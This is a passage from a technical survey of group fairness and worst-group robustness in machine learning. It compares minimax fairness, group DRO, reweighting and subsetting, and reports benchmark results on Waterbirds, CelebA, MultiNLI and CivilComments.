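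*Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) instead breaks ties by average error. Its method caps every group's error and minimizes the average error under that cap. With a cap of 20% and A at 90% of the data, it would produce the model with 5% error for A and 20% for the other group, which averages 6.5%, rather than the one with 20% error in both groups. Users can also set the cap slightly above the lowest attainable value, which sometimes reduces the average error a lot.

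Group DRO has no such rule for ties. As long as B's loss stays above A's, every update moves weight from A to B, so A's weight approaches zero and lowering A's loss barely affects the training objective. Martinez and colleagues show that minimizing a weighted sum of group risks always gives a Pareto-efficient model if every group's weight is positive. Keeping some weight on the better-served group therefore prevents increases in its risk that don't help the other group.

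Both papers show that no group does better under equal error than under minimax fairness. If a model has the same error $c$ for every group, its highest error is $c$. The minimax model's highest error is at most $c$, so none of its groups has an error above $c$. The two can give the same errors, as in the first example. The proof does not compare minimax fairness with standard training, which may serve group A better. A Pareto-efficient model does not harm one group without helping another, but it can still leave a group worse off than under standard training.

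Requiring equal errors can make every group worse off. Diana and colleagues compared a minimax algorithm with one that equalizes errors, using the same type of classifier for both. They tested them on COMPAS, a set of arrest records from Florida, where the task is to predict reoffending within two years. Under the minimax algorithm, the errors of the race and sex groups ranged from about 29.5% to 32.5%. The equalizing algorithm brought every group to between 38% and 39%, which removed most of the 3-point gap but raised even the worst-off group's error by about 6 points. If each person's group is known, deliberately adding errors to the better-served groups after minimax training would have given equality at about 32.5%. On a second dataset, of hourly bicycle rentals in Seoul grouped by season, the equalizing algorithm differed from the minimax one only in raising the errors for winter and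 autumn to the level of the worst season.

With two groups, the Pareto-efficient model with the lowest maximum error also has the smallest gap. With three groups, the model with the smallest gap can have a higher maximum error. For example, errors of 10%, 20% and 30% have a gap of 20 points, while errors of 14%, 15% and 32% have a gap of 18 points but a higher maximum. Each set is better for at least one group. Minimax models still tend to equalize the errors of at least two groups. Diana and colleagues explain that if lowering one group's error always raises another's, the highest error can be reduced until a second group's error rises to meet it. In their analysis of crime rates in US communities, grouped by race, three groups ended with nearly equal errors, while communities where white residents were the largest group had a slightly lower error.

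Their minimax algorithm returns a set of models and picks one at random for each prediction. In the earlier example of three models with losses of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6), no fixed group weights led to the minimax model, but tossing a fair coin between the first two models gives each group an expected loss of 0.5, which is better than 0.6. The algorithm comes within $\epsilon$ of the lowest possible maximum group loss after $\ln K / (2\epsilon^2)$ rounds for $K$ groups, or about 6,900 rounds for four groups and an $\epsilon$ of 0.01. The guarantee assumes that each round finds the exact minimum of a weighted loss. Linear regression meets this condition, but training a classifier for the fewest errors generally does not.

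Whether minimax fairness and equality agree also depends on what one counts. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) compares max-min fairness with equal opportunity. Max-min fairness here means making the lowest group's share of correctly selected members as high as possible, counting all members of the group. Equal opportunity means selecting the same share of the qualified people in each group. Suppose 40% of group A and 20% of group B qualify. If half of the qualified people in each group receive help, equal opportunity holds, but 20% of A's members benefit and only 10% of B's. Max-min fairness would move resources to B. The two criteria coincide if the same share of each group qualifies, or if max-min fairness counts benefits per qualified person.

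*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) cites Derek Parfit for the levelling-down objection, that reducing inequality is not desirable if it only makes the better-off group worse off. In a model of decisions to accept or reject people, *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) shows that giving more weight to the worst-off group never lowers any group's acceptance rate, but giving more weight to equality can mean accepting fewer people from the advantaged group. Martinez and colleagues leave the choice between these goals to policymakers. They suggest starting from the minimax model even when the law or a policy demands equality, since one can always add errors afterwards to make the groups equal.

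### Noise, bias and variance

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, explain unequal errors between groups by splitting each group's error into noise, bias and variance. The main prediction for people with given features is the majority vote of many models of the same kind, each trained on a random training set of the same size. The optimal prediction is the most common outcome among those people.

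Noise is the error of the optimal prediction. If 80% of patients with identical records survive, predicting survival for all of them is wrong 20% of the time, and no classifier that uses only those records can do better. Bias is the loss of the main prediction relative to the optimal one. A linear model of a curved relationship has bias however many examples it trains on. Variance measures how much the individual models disagree with their majority vote, which they tend to do more when a group supplies few training examples. Writing $E_a$ for the expected error of group $a$, Chen and colleagues prove that

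$$E_a = N_a + B_a + V_a, \qquad E_0 - E_1 = (N_0 - N_1) + (B_0 - B_1) + (V_0 - V_1).$$

When the majority vote is wrong, a model that disagrees with it is right, so variance in those cases lowers the classification error and counts as negative.

A group's error floor consists of its noise and any bias that remains in the best available model for that group. If two groups differ in noise, Chen and colleagues prove, the expected gap can be zero only if the model has extra bias or variance, or if additional information becomes available. Each remedy affects only part of the error:

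| Remedy | Part of the error it can change |
|---|---|
| Different group weights | Bias, by shifting a shared model's fit from one group to another |
| More flexible model | Bias, though variance may rise |
| More training examples from a group | Variance |
| Additional or more precise features | Noise |
| More accurate labels | Noise caused by labeling errors |
| Randomizing predictions for the better-served group | Variance, which rises for that group |

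Giving a group more weight is different from collecting more data on it. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) treats the weight as a judgment about how much a group's errors matter, while the amount of data limits how precisely anyone can estimate the best model for that judgment. Giving a group more weight also does not always shrink the gap. In the first example, shifting weight past the point where both errors are 20% could lead to errors of 30% for A and 10% for B, a gap as large as the original but in the opposite direction.

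Martinez and colleagues derive exactly what weights can change when data are unlimited and the model can take any form. For cross-entropy and for the Brier score (the squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes), the best shared prediction is

$$h(x) = \frac{\sum_a \mu_a \, p(x \mid a) \, p(y \mid x, a)}{\sum_a \mu_a \, p(x \mid a)},$$

where $\mu_a$ is the weight of group $a$, $p(x \mid a)$ is how common the features $x$ are in that group, and $p(y \mid x, a)$ is the true probability of the outcome for its members with those features. The prediction is thus a weighted average of the groups' own probabilities. Suppose certain features are equally common in both groups, but the outcome follows them 20% of the time in A and 60% of the time in B. Equal weights give a prediction of 40%, which is 20 points off for each group. Weights of 0.25 and 0.75 give 50%, which is 30 points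 off for A and 10 for B.

Each group's risk is the sum of its floor and a penalty for the distance between the shared prediction and the group's own probability. Weights affect only the penalty. If the features predict the outcome in the same way in both groups, the penalty is zero for every choice of weights, and both groups are at their floors. The penalty is also zero if the features determine group membership, because the model can then fit each group separately. Under these ideal conditions, weights matter only when the features relate to the outcome differently in the two groups (concept shift) and don't fully determine group membership. The floors may still differ in all of these cases, and removing that part of the gap requires better features or levelling down.

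Measurement error can hurt groups unequally even if it is equally large for everyone. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) analyzes linear regression on a feature measured with random error, which makes the fitted line too flat. Suppose the outcome equals the true value of the feature, the population mean is 3, and measurement error halves the slope. Predictions for a group with a mean of 4 then average 3.5, which is half a unit too low, while predictions for a group with a mean of 1 average 2, which is a full unit too high. The further a group's mean is from the population mean, the larger its average error.

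### Evidence for error floors

Results on the Adult census data look like those of a group with a high floor. Men are the larger group there and have the lower accuracy. Martinez and colleagues trained logistic regressions with three objectives and a neural network with their minimax method, and measured accuracy over five splits of the data:

| Training | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men | Gap |
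|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, logistic regression | 92.3% | 80.5% | 11.9 points |
| Balanced, logistic regression | 92.3% | 80.3% | 12.0 points |
| Minimax, logistic regression | 91.9% | 81.0% | 10.9 points |
| Minimax, neural network | 92.1% | 81.3% | 10.8 points |

Minimax training moved both accuracies in the expected direction. For the logistic regression, however, the change was about half a point, which is close to the variation between splits. Balanced training did not help men, the larger group.

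Noise is hard to measure, so a small improvement does not prove that men's error rate is at its floor. Chen and colleagues estimated bounds on the noise in several ways. A nearest-neighbor method put it between 10% and 19% for men and between 4% and 7% for women, which would account for much of the gap. Another method, based on the distance between the distributions of the two classes, gave 0.1% to 4.0% for men and 0.1% to 2.7% for women. The two estimates for men contradict each other, and if the lower one is right, most of men's errors are avoidable. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) explains that experiments often cannot estimate noise or bias directly because the best possible classifier is usually unknown.

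Variance is easier to study, because one can train on samples of different sizes. Chen and colleagues fit each group's error with a learning curve of the form

$$E_a(n_a) = \alpha_a \, n_a^{-\beta_a} + \delta_a,$$

where $n_a$ is the number of training examples from the group. The first term shrinks as data accumulate, while $\delta_a$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. On the Adult data, the gap between men and women in false negatives (high earners whom the model classifies as low earners) fell by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. The curves predict that unlimited data would still leave a gap of about 4 points in false negatives and 8 points in false positives. For predictions of book ratings from reviews, where the mean squared error was 0.224 for male authors and 0.358 for female authors, the same analysis suggests that more data on the less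 represented gender could eliminate the gap. These are extrapolations, and Chen and colleagues warn that $\delta_a$ is often difficult to estimate from realistic amounts of data.

To find out which new features might help, they looked for types of people with especially unequal errors. Among executives and managers in the Adult data, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women but only 15.7% of high-earning men. In other occupations, it missed 54.3% of high-earning women and 46.1% of high-earning men. The available features may explain managers' salaries better for men than for women. If so, a finer classification of managerial jobs could reduce the gap by adding information that group weights cannot provide.

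The same split applies to explanation models. A black box normally gives the same output for the same input, so an explanation model that uses all of the black box's inputs has no noise, and any floor on its error comes from bias.

### Networks that fit all their training data

Group weights can shift a trade-off only if they change the trained model, and in large neural networks they may not. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks with weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but after enough epochs, the results for most ratios were indistinguishable from those of unweighted training.

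The explanation concerns separable data, meaning data that the model can classify without a single training error. For a linear classifier, let the margin $m$ of an example be its score in favor of the correct class, which is positive if the prediction is right. The argument has four steps:

1. Once every training example has a positive margin, doubling all the parameters doubles every margin and lowers every loss. No finite set of parameters is best, so the parameters and margins keep growing.
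2. For large margins, the cross-entropy loss is approximately $e^{-m}$. Giving an example the weight $w$ changes this to $w e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln w)}$, which is the same as subtracting $\ln w$ from its margin.
3. This subtraction stays fixed while the margins grow. On Waterbirds, inverse-frequency reweighting gives a waterbird on land a weight of 86, and $\ln 86$ is about 4.5. That is 45% of a margin of 10 but less than 1% of a margin of 500.
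4. The examples with the smallest margins increasingly dominate the total loss. Training therefore approaches the max-margin classifier, whose smallest margin is as large as possible for parameters of a given overall size. The weights do not affect which classifier this is.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) formalize this account in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. They use margins and the implicit bias of gradient descent, which is its tendency to reach a particular solution among the many that fit the data.

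*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to methods that change the weights during training, including group DRO. Its simplest case is linear regression with more parameters than examples. Each training step changes the parameters by a linear combination of the training inputs. If those inputs are linearly independent, training can reach only one solution that fits every label from a given starting point, whatever the weights. Suppose the inputs are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the labels are 3 and 5, and all the parameters start at zero. Training ends at (3, 5, 0). More weight on the second example only makes the second parameter approach 5 sooner.

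Zhai and colleagues trained a linear model on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, and found that standard training, reweighting and group DRO all produced the same model. Their proof for neural networks with squared loss covers only very wide, fully connected networks. It also assumes small training steps, very long training, and that the weight on each example settles at a positive value. They acknowledge that these networks may behave differently from those in ordinary use. For classification without regularization, their result covers only linear models.

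When worst-group training reaches the same solution as standard training, groups can remain unequal because that solution may serve some of them poorly. Sagawa and colleagues show why in their 2020 paper. They trained networks of increasing width on CelebA with inverse-frequency weights. The narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of the worst group in training and 25.6% in testing. Wide networks made no training errors but misclassified more than 60% of the worst group in testing, despite better average accuracy. On Waterbirds, the worst-group test error was 26.6% for a small model and at least 42.4% for models large enough to fit all the training data.

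Their explanation is that large models fit the data in the way that requires the least memorization. Suppose 2,700 of 3,000 training examples have a misleading cue that matches the label, and 300 have a cue that contradicts it. A model that relies on the cue has to memorize the 300 exceptions. If the genuine feature gives the wrong answer for 30% of examples, a model that relies on it has to memorize 900. The model therefore relies on the cue, which requires less memorization, and fails on new minority examples.

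Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear classifier with many random extra features that it can use to memorize examples. The max-margin classifier's worst-group error is at least two-thirds with these features, whereas reweighting keeps it below a quarter without them. The theorem requires extreme conditions, including a nearly noiseless misleading cue and a minority of at most one example in 2,001. In simulations with a 10% minority, the harm was smaller but still clear, with worst-group errors of about 55% for very large models and 28.5% for the best small one. The harm disappeared when they replaced the misleading cue with random noise or made the groups equal in size.

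### What restores the effect of weights

L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters, stops the margins from growing indefinitely, so the weights keep some influence. Byrd and Lipton found that it partly restored the weights' effect, whereas dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did not. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) adds that batch normalization, which rescales values inside a network, also helped in those experiments. Relying on L2 regularization complicates tuning, because the effect of a given weight then depends on the strength of a penalty that has nothing to do with groups.

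A weak regularization penalty changes the model little if it still lets the model fit the training data closely. Zhai and colleagues prove that, for very wide networks with squared loss, if the training loss falls below $\epsilon$, the predictions differ from those of standard training by at most on the order of $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. In their experiment with six images, all three methods produced the same model with a penalty of 0.1, but three different models with a penalty of 10, none of which fit the training data fully. This is consistent with group DRO needing strong regularization on large networks.

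Early stopping ends training while the loss weights still matter. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) points out that results about where training ends cannot explain why this helps, so it analyzes the course of training instead. The timing of the stop can be important. When Hill and colleagues balanced groups by upweighting or oversampling, worst-group accuracy fell sharply during training on CelebA and on CivilComments, a collection of online comments. On MultiNLI, it collapsed only with upweighting. Zhai and colleagues are less optimistic about early stopping in general, citing benchmarks based on real applications where robust methods did not significantly outperform standard training even with early stopping.

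Subsetting has an effect because the proofs assume that every example has a positive weight, and removing an example in effect gives it a weight of zero. In the memorization example, subsetting would leave 300 examples of each kind. A model that relies on the cue would still have to memorize 300 examples, but a model that relies on the genuine feature would have to memorize only 30% of 600, or 180, so relying on the genuine feature would now require less memorization. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues measured a worst-group error of 15.1% for a large network with subsetting, compared with 25.6% for the best small network with reweighting. Average errors were nearly the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%.

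Changing the loss function can also help. If the loss falls as $1/m$ instead of exponentially, a weight of 4 has the same effect as dividing the margin $m$ by 4, however large the margin becomes, since $4/m = 1/(m/4)$. Zhai and colleagues suggest using losses of this type, or losses that require larger margins for smaller groups, to keep group priorities in effect throughout training.

### Upweighting compared with downsampling

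Although reweighting (also called upweighting) and subsetting (also called downsampling) behave so differently in large networks, both have the balanced objective when data is unlimited. Welfert, Stromberg and Sankar (2024) prove this for any loss function and any data distribution in *Theoretical Guarantees of Data Augmented Last Layer Retraining Methods*. Any difference between the two methods must therefore come from limited data or from the way training proceeds.

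Welfert and colleagues also calculate the errors for last-layer retraining with squared loss. They assume two classes and two backgrounds, features that follow a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in all four groups, and a background that shifts the features in a direction unrelated to the class. Suppose the two classes are two standard deviations apart, as are the two backgrounds, and each of the two minority groups makes up 5% of the data. By their formulas, standard training has an error of about 36% for the minority groups and 9% for the majority groups, while upweighting and downsampling both give about 16% for all four. Both methods close the gap because the four groups are equally hard to classify, but they also raise the majority groups' error and increase the average error from 11% to 16%.

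Downsampling discards examples that matter when data are limited. In the theory of Welfert and colleagues, the squared error of the estimated parameters shrinks in proportion to the total number of examples for upweighting, but only in proportion to the size of the smallest group for downsampling. In simulations, downsampling did worse with very small samples, but the difference soon disappeared as the samples grew. The table gives worst-group errors for last-layer retraining on real images and on CMNIST, in which the color of a handwritten digit is a misleading cue.

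| Method | CMNIST | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 9.1% | 56.7% | 14.5% |
| Upweighting | 5.4% | 21.7% | 10.0% |
| Downsampling | 7.0% | 19.3% | 9.9% |

Upweighting does better than downsampling on CMNIST. Downsampling's 2.4-point advantage on CelebA is smaller than its standard deviation of 3.1 points over ten runs. All of these models were strongly regularized, so the results do not contradict the finding that upweighting fails in models that fit all their training data.

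*Thumb on the Scale* (2025) analyzes last layers with many features relative to the number of training examples. It finds that downsampling the larger class to the size of the smaller one gives much higher error for both classes than upweighting, which seems to conflict with the conclusion of Sagawa and colleagues. Downsampling raises the ratio of features to examples. If the smaller class makes up 10% of the data, downsampling keeps only 20% of the examples, so the ratio rises fivefold. The two methods have the same error only in the limit as the ratio approaches zero. The upweighting here uses the optimal weights for the model and data, whereas Sagawa and colleagues used inverse-frequency weights and trained until the weights no longer mattered. The analysis also balances classes, not groups with a misleading cue, so removing majority examples cannot help by reducing the model's reliance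 on such a cue.

*Fairness-Enhancing Data Augmentation Methods for Worst-Group Accuracy* (Welfert, Stromberg and Sankar, 2025) extends the comparison to noisy labels, because both techniques rely heavily on accurate ones. Even a low rate of labeling errors can distort a small group. If 5% of the background labels in the Waterbirds training data were wrong, about 53 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water would be labeled as waterbirds on land. About 53 of the 56 waterbirds actually on land would keep their correct label, so only about half of the images given that group's large weight would belong to it.

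## Benchmark experiments with known misleading cues

Most experiments on worst-group training use the same four datasets: Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI. In each, a cue matches the label for most examples and misleads for a minority. The cue is the background of the photograph in Waterbirds and the person's sex in CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair. In CivilComments, the task is to recognize toxic comments and the cue is the mention of a demographic identity, such as female or Muslim, which appears in 58% of toxic comments and 38% of the others. In MultiNLI, 76% of the sentence pairs with a negation word ("no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing") in the second sentence are contradictions, compared with 30% of the other pairs. Each combination of label and cue is a group, so MultiNLI has six groups and the other datasets have four each.

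These conditions favor worst-group training. The researchers know the cue, so they can define the groups it misleads. The genuine feature is also present in every group, since a man's hair is as visible in a photograph as a woman's. The lowest achievable error should therefore be similar across groups, and a large gap probably means the model relies on the cue.

### Why standard training fails

LaBonte and colleagues list the group sizes in CelebA:

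| Group | Training images | Share of training data | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, not blond | 71,629 | 44.0% | 9,767 |
| Men, not blond | 66,874 | 41.1% | 7,535 |
| Women, blond | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,480 |
| Men, blond | 1,387 | 0.9% | 180 |

Only 2% of the men are blond. A model that recognized hair color perfectly in women but classified every man as not blond would be right for 99.1% of the training images and for none of the blond men. Correcting its errors on blond men would therefore do little to reduce the average loss that standard training minimizes.

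Sagawa and colleagues observed two forms of this failure in their 2019 experiments. With the usual settings, a standard network classified 99.9% of the worst group's training images correctly but only 41.1% of its test images. It had apparently memorized these training images without learning to recognize blond hair in men. A much stronger penalty on large parameters prevented this memorization, but the network then did poorly on the worst group even in training, with an accuracy of 40.4% on training images and 37.8% on test images. Its average test accuracy was still 95.8%.

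Group DRO also reached only 41.1% with the usual settings, which let the network fit all the training data. With the stronger penalty, it reached 93.4% on the worst group's training images and 86.7% on its test images.

### The original group DRO results

In their main comparison, Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method's penalty and stopping point by worst-group validation accuracy. Balanced training here means group oversampling. The last column is average accuracy minus worst-group accuracy.

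| Dataset | Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 97.0% | 63.7% | 33.3 points |
| Waterbirds | Balanced | 95.1% | 88.0% | 7.1 points |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% | 2.1 points |
| CelebA | Standard | 94.9% | 47.8% | 47.1 points |
| CelebA | Balanced | 92.9% | 83.3% | 9.6 points |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 92.9% | 88.9% | 4.0 points |
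| MultiNLI | Standard | 82.8% | 66.4% | 16.4 points |
| MultiNLI | Balanced | 81.2% | 64.8% | 16.4 points |
| MultiNLI | Group DRO | 81.4% | 77.7% | 3.7 points |

Group DRO greatly improved the worst group's accuracy and narrowed the gap on all three datasets, but some groups did worse than before. On Waterbirds, average accuracy fell by 3.5 points, so at least one group must have lost 3.5 points or more. The losses were much smaller than the worst group's gain of 27.7 points, but they affected larger groups.

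Part of the drop in average accuracy on Waterbirds came from the correction for group size that Sagawa and colleagues added to each group's training loss. Without it, the smallest group's accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. The correction raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

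Balanced training achieved most of the improvement on the two image datasets. Group DRO's 5.6-point lead over balanced training on CelebA is uncertain, because the test set includes only 180 blond men and the two results have standard errors of 2.8 and 2.3 points. On MultiNLI, balanced training did slightly worse than standard training for the worst group.

### Simple balancing and better-tuned baselines

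Idrissi and colleagues reran the comparison in 2021 with 50 combinations of settings for every method, five runs of each combination, and CivilComments as a fourth dataset. These are their worst-group accuracies under worst-group selection:

| Training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Class reweighting | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
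| Group reweighting | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Group subsetting | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

Among the methods that use group labels in training, the only statistically significant difference was group DRO's lead on MultiNLI. Excluding MultiNLI, group subsetting averages 82.2%, while group reweighting and group DRO both average 81.3%. On Waterbirds, subsetting had the highest accuracy of all the methods with only 224 training images. Idrissi and colleagues therefore asked whether the benchmarks were too easy or the other methods made poor use of the remaining data.

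They suggest that group DRO does better on MultiNLI because the cue is relevant to only a small part of the data. About 7% of the training pairs contain a negation word, so a model must learn other features anyway. Balancing completely breaks the link between negation and contradiction, but subsetting leaves only 9,126 of the 206,175 pairs, and reweighting gives a sixth of the total weight to a group with 0.7% of the data. Group DRO can adjust its weights to suit the milder problem.

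Group labels mattered more for selecting models than for training them. Class reweighting, which does not use group labels in training, averaged 76.2% over the four datasets, 4.3 points less than group DRO. Selecting models by average accuracy lowered the class reweighting result by 13.1 points. Restricting the search to weakly regularized models also lowered results, by 12 points for group reweighting and 10.3 for group DRO, but only 1.5 for group subsetting. This fits the theory that weighting examples loses its effect in networks that fit all their training data, while removing examples remains effective.

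The benefit of group DRO also depends heavily on how well researchers tune standard training. *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Jeong, Kahng and Kim, 2025) repeats the original comparison with a strong penalty for every method. It also reports results on SubpopBench, a collection of datasets for testing performance across groups. The table compares worst-group accuracies from these and the earlier experiments.

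| Experiment | Waterbirds, standard | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, standard | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeong and colleagues, strong penalty | 23.5% | 84.1% | 39.2% | 85.7% |
| Sagawa and colleagues, main comparison | 63.7% | 91.4% | 47.8% | 88.9% |
| SubpopBench | 69.1% | 78.6% | 62.6% | 89.0% |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% | 87.1% | 79.7% | 86.9% |

Group DRO's lead over standard training on Waterbirds ranges from 1.6 to 60.6 points, mainly because standard training's results vary so much. A strong penalty helps group DRO but harms standard training. In the 2019 experiments on Waterbirds, it cut standard training's worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3%. Using the same strong penalty for both methods therefore exaggerates the benefit of changing the training objective. The wide search by Idrissi and colleagues probably explains why their standard models did so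 well. On MultiNLI, group DRO's lead is more consistent, at 11.3 points in the original comparison, 10.4 in Idrissi and colleagues' comparison and 9.2 on SubpopBench.

### Results with image-text models

Newer pretrained networks have not eliminated these gaps. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP, a family of models trained on images and their captions from the web. CLIP can classify an image without further training by checking whether it matches "a photo of a waterbird" better than "a photo of a landbird". Used this way on Waterbirds, the larger of the paper's two main models, ViT-L/14, had an average accuracy of 88.2% but only 26.5% on the worst group. The misleading association was therefore present before any training on the benchmark's data.

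Zhu and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on CLIP's features. For the larger model, standard training gave an average accuracy of 97.6% on Waterbirds and a worst-group accuracy of 65.9%, while group DRO gave 96.4% and 90.8%. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy shrank from 31.7 points to 5.6, and average accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. For the smaller model, a ResNet-50, the gap shrank from 85.6 points to 8.7, but average accuracy fell from 93.5% to 83.8%. The smaller model's features may separate the bird from the background less well, so a linear classifier that ignores the background would also lose useful information about the bird.

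On CelebA, group DRO reduced the difference from 66.4 to 2.9 points for the larger model and from 82.8 to 5.4 points for the smaller one. Average accuracy fell by 3.5 and 5.2 points.

### Class balancing over long training runs

Balancing the classes needs no group labels, but its benefit may not last. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks with three kinds of class balancing until the models had nearly fitted the training data. On CelebA and CivilComments, the datasets with the most uneven classes, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training when they oversampled or upweighted the smaller class. By the end, neither method did better than training without class balancing.

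The likely cause is overfitting to the small group within the smaller class. With upsampling on CelebA, half of all draws are images of blond people, so 20 epochs of training use each image of a blond man about 67 times and each image of a non-blond person about 12 times. Upweighting has the same effect on the expected loss without the extra draws. Stopping early at a well-chosen point seems to prevent the collapse. This may explain why Idrissi and colleagues, who used group labels to tune the stopping point, had good results with class reweighting.

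The best method differed between datasets. Class subsetting did best on CelebA, with a worst-group accuracy of 74.1%. LaBonte and colleagues' combination of partial subsetting and upsampling did best on the other two datasets with uneven classes, reaching 81.1% on Waterbirds and 77.6% on CivilComments. They found that validation accuracy on the worse of the two classes, which requires no group labels, picked the same method as worst-group accuracy on all three datasets. Group labels may therefore be less important for choosing among these methods than for choosing among all possible settings and stopping points.

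The effect of model size also depended on class balancing. Sagawa and colleagues had found in 2020 that larger networks did worse for minority groups. LaBonte and colleagues found that, with suitable balancing, larger pretrained networks generally had higher worst-group accuracy, with gains of up to 12 points for models that fitted all their training data and up to 40 points for models that did not. Without suitable balancing, larger models showed no clear benefit or did worse.

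Even with balanced classes, the features of minority groups had a different spread. For each group, LaBonte and colleagues took the features that enter the network's last layer and computed their covariance matrix, which describes how much they vary in each direction. The matrix's largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_1$, is the variance in the direction where the features vary most. For each class $y$, they then calculated

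$$\rho^{(y)} = \frac{\lambda_1(\text{minority group in class } y)}{\lambda_1(\text{majority group in class } y)}.$$

This ratio was at least 1 for every class on all four benchmarks, except in one of the three runs on CelebA. A group with a wider spread can have more errors than another group centered equally far from the decision boundary. Suppose both groups are centered 2 units from the boundary and their features follow a bell curve. About 2% of a group falls on the wrong side if its standard deviation in the direction of the boundary is 1, and about 16% does if it is 2.

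The evidence that the spread causes the gaps is limited. On the three benchmarks with two classes, the class with the larger ratio also had the larger accuracy gap in eight of nine runs. On MultiNLI, which has three classes, the class with the largest ratio had the largest gap in only one of three runs, the rate expected by chance. The group with the largest eigenvalue was always a minority group but not always the one with the lowest accuracy.

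### Group balance in last-layer retraining

An earlier study found that last-layer retraining helped even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data, an apparent "free lunch". In December 2025, Hill and colleagues, some of whom had worked on that study, attributed the benefit mainly to better group balance.

They had first suspected neural collapse, in which long training pulls the features of all examples in a class towards a single point, but the experiments did not support this. Under this hypothesis, majority examples would dominate that point and bias the last layer. Held-out examples would not have collapsed, so retraining on them could find a max-margin classifier that relied less on the cue. In the experiments, however, the features did not fully collapse on any of the four benchmarks, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. Retraining also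 approached the max-margin classifier very slowly, and a group's smallest margin predicted its test accuracy poorly, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53.

Group balance explained the results better, even in experiments that did not vary it directly. Retraining gave no clear improvement over standard training on any benchmark when neither stage used class balancing and the held-out data had the same mix of groups as the training data. On MultiNLI, where the classes are already balanced, standard training did better than every version of retraining.

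Hill and colleagues then explained why two published methods had seemed to work without group labels. The first was class-balanced retraining. On CelebA and CivilComments, it had started from networks that class upsampling had already damaged, leaving more room for improvement. On Waterbirds, it had used validation images, 11% of which are waterbirds on land, compared with 1.2% of the training images.

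The second method, automatic feature reweighting, weights each held-out example in proportion to $e^{-\gamma \hat{p}}$, after adjusting for class size. Here $\hat{p}$ is the probability that the original network gives to the correct class. With $\gamma$ set to 4, an example with a probability of 0.1 gets about 25 times the weight of one with a probability of 0.9. Minority examples are more likely to have low probabilities, so this shifts weight towards them without identifying their group.

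Last-layer retraining remains useful because it needs few labeled examples and little computation. On CelebA, upweighting had reduced a network's worst-group accuracy, but class-balanced retraining of the last layer restored it to about the level of the best class-balanced network. This suggests that the features keep much of their useful information when worst-group accuracy collapses during long training. Average accuracy was generally similar to standard training. Balancing groups still gave higher worst-group accuracy than balancing only classes.

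### Changes within the minority group

Benchmark tests usually assume that a minority group looks the same in training and testing. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) makes one group in each dataset look different in testing. In its version of CelebA, blond men never wear glasses in the training data and always wear them in the test data. The table compares results on the original and changed versions, where the difference is again average accuracy minus worst-group accuracy.

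| Method | Worst group, original | Worst group, changed | Difference, original | Difference, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 89.3% | 59.8% | 3.3 points | 32.6 points |
| Last-layer retraining | 80.7% | 50.3% | 9.9 points | 40.2 points |
| Jo and colleagues' method | 90.4% | 72.1% | 2.3 points | 19.2 points |

With group DRO, most of the gap it normally closes on CelebA returned. Average accuracy fell only from 92.6% to 92.4%, because blond men barely affect it. Group DRO prepares a model for a different mix of the training groups, but not for new kinds of people within a group.

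Jo and colleagues' method adds some protection against such changes. During training, it shifts each example's features a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, then trains on the shifted features. The maximum distance is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the group's size, so in the original CelebA it is about seven times as large for blond men as for non-blond women. The method cut the difference on the changed data from 32.6 points to 19.2, still much larger than the difference on the original data.

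The damage depends on the kind of change. For Waterbirds, Jo and colleagues limited the group of waterbirds on land to waterfowl in training and seabirds in testing. This change of species lowered Group DRO's worst-group accuracy by about 2.4 points, from 94.1% on the original version with corrected labels to 91.7%. Without the corrections, accuracy on the original version was only 90.6%, because the dataset labels three species of landbird as waterbirds.

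### Gaps with other causes

Correcting the labels also reduced the remaining gap between average and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 2.1 points to 0.6. A 33-point gap can therefore almost disappear if it comes from a cue the model can learn to ignore, and part of what remains may be label noise. The four benchmarks provide much less evidence about groups whose features are less informative or relate differently to the outcome, and group weights cannot make such groups equally easy to predict.

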